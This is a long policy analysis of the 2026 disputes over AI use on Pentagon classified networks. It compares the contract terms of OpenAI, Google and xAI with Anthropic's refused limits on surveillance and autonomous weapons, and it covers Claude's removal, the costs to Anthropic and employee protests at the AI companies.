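OpenAI reached its deal on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, and published the main terms a day later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are nearly the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

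The contract nevertheless contains the clause that Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow refer to existing rules. For example, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. This is much weaker than Anthropic's restriction, because the department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each strike.

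OpenAI has a better argument about hardware. Its models will run only in the cloud, on government-approved servers, and not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio. But a model on a distant server could choose targets and send them to weapons over a network, and a missile shield would probably depend on such links anyway. The cloud rule therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but doesn't exclude them all. It also covers only this contract, and the Pentagon could ask for a different arrangement in the next.

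The first version of the surveillance clause mostly restated the law too. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing surveillance laws and orders. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

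This amendment appears to go beyond the law, since government lawyers maintain that buying such data needs no warrant. It also covers the practice that worried Amodei most. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a last deal when Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Only one anonymous source described the offer. If the source was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI over a weekend what it had just denied Anthropic, unless it thought OpenAI's wording still left it enough freedom to use such data.

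The ban's wording could still be read to permit some surveillance of Americans. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might also allow a search aimed at foreigners, even if it collects data on thousands of Americans. The published text doesn't define surveillance, and Michael evidently doesn't regard the bulk collection of public information as mass surveillance. A court would probably give the sentence about purchased data some effect, because the two sides would otherwise have had no reason to add it. But a court will hear the question only if OpenAI discovers a breach and is willing to sue its customer.

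OpenAI also said that later changes in the law would not matter, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions departmental policy without a date, and the published surveillance clauses do not tie the contract to the February version of Executive Order 12333. Other parts of the contract may fix the rules more firmly.

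### OpenAI's control over a running model

Besides the contract, OpenAI relied on its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model, over which it said it kept "full discretion". These include classifiers, programs that check how people use the model and can flag or block a request. OpenAI said it would run and update the classifiers itself, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government. It claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

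Anthropic had nothing like this after it delivered Claude. If OpenAI described its deal accurately, it got weaker promises on weapons than Anthropic had, but a much better chance of noticing violations.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic looks odd beside its agreement with OpenAI. In his March memo, Michael justified the designation partly by the fear that Anthropic might interfere with a running model, which it could not do. OpenAI updates its own classifiers and so could start blocking requests overnight, yet the Pentagon had accepted that arrangement days before the memo. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more. OpenAI may also have less control in practice than its announcement suggests, because its staff can work on a classified network only as far as the Pentagon lets them.

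Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that contract papers released in September include an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the amendment. OpenAI said that the released text was an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at the company's request. The Pentagon also denied that the wording was in the final deal. But The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

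The papers show what the Pentagon asked for, but not whether OpenAI agreed. The request was not sinister, since Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. But if a model rarely refuses, the classifiers have to catch nearly every prohibited use, and the public knows how they work only from OpenAI's own statements.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Much less is public about the other two developers. The Intercept reported that the government had by September released paperwork for OpenAI's classified work but not the equivalent for its rivals.

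xAI was the first to accept. In the last week of February it became the second company, after Anthropic, with approval for classified work, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). It reportedly agreed to "all lawful uses" without asking for exceptions. (The Pentagon's list of eight companies names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.)

Google followed in late April. Its contract, first described by The Information, allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The contract also mentions both of Anthropic's concerns. Tom's Hardware quotes language under which the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It isn't clear whether the oversight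 condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the contract would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

Two other terms reported by 9to5Google weaken these limits further. Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters "at the government's request". OpenAI says it has kept control of its own settings and filters. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The reported terms support that reading, though it is hard to be sure without the full contract. Google's spokesperson spoke of a public and private "consensus" against the two uses, which suggests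 a shared attitude more than an obligation.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Set by a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful uses" |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | No known limit |
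| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not" be used, perhaps unless a human oversees it | No known limit |
| Control of safeguards on classified networks | None after delivery | OpenAI says it runs and updates them | Google adjusts them if the government asks | Unknown |

MeriTalk reported that Michael told a conference "the whole industry agrees" to serve the Pentagon in the same way "except for one". The table shows that he exaggerated. The three developers had all accepted lawful use as the general rule, but OpenAI obtained a term on purchased data that apparently nobody else has.

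Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI get firmer limits. OpenAI's announcement answered both of Anthropic's objections, and the public criticism that led to the amendment came from people comparing the two companies. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. But Google signed on looser terms two months later, after every supplier had seen what happened to Anthropic. Google may have feared the same treatment, or it may never have wanted firmer limits. All three of Anthropic's rivals had already dropped their usual safeguards for unclassified military work before the standoff became a crisis.

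Around the time of the deal, Google left a $100 million programme to develop drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. Whatever Google's reasons were, the Pentagon still included it in the 1 May announcement. A company can apparently decline a particular weapons project without much trouble if it doesn't insist on a general rule.

### The removal of Claude

The six months that Hegseth allowed for removing Claude would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued a memo that allowed 180 days, until 2 September. She issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Judge Lin had blocked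 one of the two designations a week earlier.

Some of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Complying was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought uses Claude.

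The military's own systems were a bigger problem, especially Maven, which American forces were using in Iran. MeriTalk reported that in March Michael predicted little disruption and said the department had already been adopting alternatives. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to another model.

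An instruction that works well with Claude may produce a worse answer, or one in a different format, from GPT or Gemini, so engineers who replace one model with another have to rewrite and retest their instructions. They also have to check the new model's mistakes, which will differ from the old one's, and users have to learn those mistakes too. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer than removing the software. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

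On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't explain how he measured the 90%. It could be a share of programs, users or requests, and the remaining 10% might include the tasks that were hardest to move.

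The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Only days earlier, sources had said Claude was still in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Perhaps most of Maven's users had switched by the summer, but a few commands or functions had not. The sources could also have been out of date, or Michael could have exaggerated. In any case, the removal took about seven months, and the Pentagon seems to have finished within days of its final deadline.

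### Signs of lost capability

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon cancelled an operation, or that one failed, because it was giving up Claude. Such evidence would be hard to find because the systems are secret, and there may be none because the Pentagon kept using Claude until it had replacements. Futurism's *Killer Claude* noted that the military was relying heavily on Claude for the attack on Iran just after Trump had told agencies to stop using it immediately. Amodei had offered to keep supplying Claude during the transition, so Anthropic never tried to pressure the Pentagon by suddenly withdrawing it.

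Accounts of the new models are mixed. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong motive to say so, and the comparison may have been unfair, because the Pentagon was unlikely to be installing new versions of Claude after banning it. Circlo quotes a contractor who considered Claude the best model and said that the Pentagon's career IT staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". One unnamed contractor is also weak evidence, but the complaint about wasted training fits what others had predicted.

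A US official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude would have had the same problem on that portal, so the comparison does not show that the ban made the military 12 times slower.

So the refusal took up staff time, required retraining, and perhaps lowered quality for a while. The effect on the two disputed uses was even smaller. Anthropic's terms covered every model on the classified networks until the Pentagon approved xAI in late February. Installing Grok took longer, but the approval gave the Pentagon a supplier that reportedly set no limits of its own. Google's deal in April added another supplier, with very weak limits. By May, the Pentagon could, on paper, do more with AI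 on its classified networks than it could in January.

No public report shows the Pentagon using a language model to run a fully autonomous weapon or to profile Americans in bulk, and officials continue to deny any interest in either. Anthropic could not prevent the military from doing these things, but it kept its own product out of both uses, which matters if one thinks a company is responsible for what its product does.

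The standoff may also have made the next refusal less effective. Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He wanted several suppliers because the best model can change from month to month. But a department with several models installed can also replace one of them much faster than it replaced Claude. If Google or OpenAI objected to some use next year, the Pentagon could perhaps just send the work to a different model.

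### What refusing cost Anthropic

The contract accounted for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, when the company's annual revenue was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Hegseth's order to military contractors threatened much larger losses. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company was on course to lose billions of dollars, and Anthropic warned in court that it could lose that much in 2026.

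Some customers did leave. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. The firm's managing partner said that companies with large defence contracts read the Pentagon's requirements very strictly. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that lawyers expected bigger contractors such as Lockheed Martin to do the same, even though the ban might not survive in court. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly dropped a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic.

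Anthropic avoided the worst outcome. The Pentagon narrowed Hegseth's order so that it covered only work on defence contracts, and Judge Lin's injunction in March allowed civilian agencies to buy Claude again. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but called the company's interests "primarily financial", MeriTalk reported.

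Anthropic also had a large civilian business to rely on. According to Axios, the company said shortly before the blacklisting that eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude. Under Hegseth's original order, Anthropic could have lost any of them that also worked for the Pentagon. The narrower ban let those companies keep using Claude for everything except defence work.

Refusing may still have lost Anthropic a lot of money. Nobody knows how much it would have earned from military customers, or how many companies avoided Claude without announcing it. It might also have done far worse without Lin's injunction. The financial risk of refusing depends heavily on which company refuses. Anthropic was unusually able to bear the loss of the Pentagon's business because its customers were mostly civilian. J2's start-ups could not take that risk, and few companies that depend on defence contracts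 could.

### The government's interest in Mythos

The administration remained interested in Anthropic's technology. The company's Mythos models are especially good at cybersecurity work, which makes them valuable to a government trying to find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does. MeriTalk reported that, soon after the agreements of 1 May, Michael treated these models as separate from the dispute while insisting that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War".

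The government wants a security tool from a company it has formally called a danger to security, which is awkward. A possible defence is that using Mythos doesn't require much trust in Anthropic, because an engineer can check whether a flaw it reports in a program exists. An officer in the middle of a battle has less chance to check a targeting recommendation. But this defence works only for some uses of Mythos, and it suggests that the government could also have managed the risk from Claude one use at a time, without blacklisting the whole company.

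By September, members of the administration were contradicting each other in public. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". A day later, Michael posted that it was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Curi attributes part of the earlier hostility to personality differences with Amodei, and notes that Anthropic had since given co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. That seems to have helped with other parts of the government, but it did not get Anthropic back into the Pentagon.

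## Whether employees can hold a company to its limits

Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions during the talks with the Pentagon, and its management could have given up the last two. The people most likely to object were its employees, who train the models and could easily find work elsewhere. Protests by Google's staff in 2018 had already helped end that company's part in a military project.

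### Reports of unease at Anthropic

The claim that Anthropic's engineers were unhappy comes mainly from one sentence in a February Axios story about the Pentagon's threat to cut Anthropic off. Citing a single anonymous source, Axios wrote that the company faced "internal disquiet among its engineers about working with the Pentagon". Axios didn't say how many engineers were unhappy or why.

Read literally, the sentence is about discomfort with military work in general, not worry about a particular operation. The only sign of such worry is the disputed question to Palantir about the Venezuela raid. An executive reportedly asked it, so it is weak evidence of what engineers thought. Albergotti had found that some people at the company feared the military would trust the models too soon. That fear is closer to Amodei's argument about reliability than to an objection to working with soldiers.

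The evidence that staff supported the refusal is better. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic employees cheered the company's moves in online posts on the day of the blacklisting. An engineer could well have been both uneasy about the Pentagon and pleased that Amodei had stood up to it. But the refusal would not have satisfied anyone who opposed all military work, because Anthropic still wanted to supply the armed forces.

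Federal agents fatally shot American citizens in Minneapolis that January, during protests against immigration enforcement. Reuters wrote in its story on the standoff that the deaths had added to concern among some people in Silicon Valley that the government might use their tools for violence. It didn't say how many people felt this way or whether any of them worked on Claude, beyond noting that Amodei was among several Anthropic co-founders who criticised the shootings. Amodei's case against domestic surveillance depends on the possibility that an American government will turn its power on its own citizens, and that possibility seemed less far-fetched after the shootings.

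### What gives staff leverage, and what limits it

Few people know how to train a leading AI model, and competitors are keen to hire them. If Amodei had signed the "any lawful use" clause, he would still have needed engineers willing to adapt Claude for the Pentagon. Their refusal could probably have delayed work on autonomous weapons for longer than work on surveillance, which needed less new engineering.

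Anthropic's employees may also care more than most about what their company stands for. Fortune (2026) pointed out two days before the deadline that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought commercial pressure was diverting it from its mission. Anthropic had since decided against putting advertisements in Claude or building romantic chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested that Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon could help it recruit "idealistic engineers".

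By early March, this support had made it harder for Amodei to back down. Reuters, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, said he could not be seen to capitulate "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". Investors wanted a settlement, and venture capital firms sought one through their contacts in the administration. One person told Reuters the trouble was "an ego and diplomacy problem". But Amodei had already refused in public on 26 February, and there is no evidence that he wanted to give in but his staff stopped him.

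Secrecy is one obstacle to employee pressure. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, so its engineers could not know whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two restrictions. Those with security clearances might learn more but could go to prison for revealing it. Ordinary confidentiality agreements can also keep employees quiet. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks.

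Money may discourage protest too. AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, and in February Anthropic was heading for a public offering. Engineers who resigned then might have lost unvested shares, while those who stayed had a financial interest in a quick settlement because the blacklisting threatened the company's value.

Even if employees overcome all this, they can only control what their own employer sells, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

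### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

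According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), the protesters' objections contributed to Google's decision to give up the drone work, which Amazon and Microsoft then took over. The Pentagon therefore kept its programme, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it.

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting its new principles, Google removed the passage ruling out weapons and surveillance. It had never promised to avoid all military work. By the end of 2025, Gemini was running on GenAI.mil. Google's staff had won a policy that management could later withdraw, much as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

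Giving way to employees also had milder consequences for Google in 2018 than it would have had in 2026. Google lost one contract and some goodwill in Washington, but nobody declared it a danger to national security. After what happened to Anthropic, an executive whose staff demanded a similar withdrawal had to consider that the company might be blacklisted.

### Amodei's memo to his staff

On the evening of 27 February, within hours of the blacklisting and the announcement of OpenAI's deal, Amodei sent a memo of about 1,600 words to Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees. The Information, a technology news site, published it on 4 March. The Decoder gives the fullest summary.

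Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He reasoned that a model can't check the facts it would need to refuse the right requests, so users can often get around its safeguards by misdescribing the data. He also said the Pentagon's last offer was to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is close to the anonymous account of Michael's final telephone call, but it comes from a named source, though not an impartial one.

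The memo covered much more than the contract. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He called some of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies".

He also complained that Palantir had offered Anthropic software to block certain uses because it assumed Anthropic's real problem was "some unhappy employees" who needed placating. According to TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'*, he accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about safeguards. He thought the public already saw through OpenAI's account of its deal and worried mainly that OpenAI's staff would believe it, calling them "sort of a gullible bunch". This was unfair and tactless, because many of them had just signed a letter backing Anthropic. Nolan reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo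 calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026) that several people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised him for it.

Amodei often writes long messages to his employees, which almost never reach the press. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) could find only one earlier case, a note about seeking investors in the Middle East. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the later message or why. Amodei said that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

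People involved in the discussions told Semafor that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked. Michael had written that morning that the two sides were "very close". After Amodei apologised the next day, Michael posted that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. The memo may well have ended the chance of a compromise, although Hegseth had already signed the formal designations on 3 March.

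The government then used the memo in court. In his sworn statement of 17 March, Michael cited The Information's article as part of the case for distrusting Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the article was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed his determination. The determination did not mention the memo, and nothing suggested that the government had known about it. The memo therefore could not have been a reason for his decision. It was also odd for the government to rely on the memo while denying that it had punished Anthropic for its opinions, since much of what made the memo offensive was its criticism of Trump.

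The episode gives executives a reason to tell their staff less. Employees depend on frank accounts of negotiations like this one to know whether their company is keeping its promises, but Amodei's frankness became evidence against Anthropic.

### Letters from Google and OpenAI staff

Employees at Anthropic's competitors organised before the deadline on 27 February. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff at Google and OpenAI also signed a separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on the day of the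 deadline, and by 10 March there were nearly 900.

Workers with groups that have broader aims, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Alphabet Workers Union and No Azure for Apartheid, also issued an open letter that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

The idea behind "We Will Not Be Divided" was sensible, because a company that refuses alone can expect to lose the work to a competitor, as Google did in 2018, but the Pentagon would have no alternative if every leading developer refused. However, xAI had reportedly already accepted "all lawful uses", so the Pentagon would have had one willing supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both done what their employees asked. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the deadline. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Fortune that the companies had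 let the administration "play them off against one another as market competitors".

### The protest inside OpenAI

OpenAI's deal angered some of its staff, and a few criticised it under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company of "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he personally didn't think "this deal was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, wanted independent lawyers to examine the new wording.

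The evidence about everyone else is thinner. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* quotes an employee who told CNN anonymously that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said many also accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China and were upset mainly by the rush. Others resented the praise for Anthropic, which had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny.

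On 2 March, three days after signing the deal, OpenAI announced the amendment on surveillance and purchased data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment is the strongest evidence that employees changed a contract in 2026, because it dealt with one of the two uses they were complaining about at the time. But OpenAI was also losing customers. Claude had risen to the top of Apple's App Store, and TechRadar reported a sharp rise in people uninstalling ChatGPT. No published account separates the effects of the two pressures, and it may have taken both to persuade Altman.

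The employees got only part of what they wanted. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI has still published only parts of the contract, so most of its staff must judge the deal on the same excerpts as the public.

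At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman said that OpenAI could not choose between military operations. An employee might think that the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The quotation comes from one unnamed source in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. A separate Bloomberg account, carried by NDTV, is similar and adds that the Pentagon was willing to hear OpenAI's technical advice.

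Amodei and Altman both believe that companies should stay out of operational decisions. An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore argue for a general rule about surveillance or weapons, but one who objects to a particular war can do little except resign.

At least one person resigned over OpenAI's deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". There is no sign that her departure changed the contract.

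### The employees' court brief and Google's decision

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, a group of Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting the company in San Francisco. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, while Judge Lin counted 38 in August. All of them, including Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness and discourage the people who understand the technology best from discussing its dangers. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief in the Washington appeals court on 13 March, according to Clearinghouse.

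Lin cited the San Francisco brief when she found that the government's measures would deter people from speaking. But the government had not contested that point, so Anthropic would probably have won on it anyway. The Washington judges ruled against the company. The signatories were also not acting against their employers' interests, because Altman had publicly opposed the designation and any AI developer could be the next to receive one.

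Asking Google to turn down a contract was a bigger demand, and the company did not agree. In late April, about two months after the letters, it signed its own deal for classified networks. Google may have asked for the contract's loose wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons partly to reassure its staff, but no public report connects that wording to the letters. The wording is also much weaker than the limits the employees had asked for.
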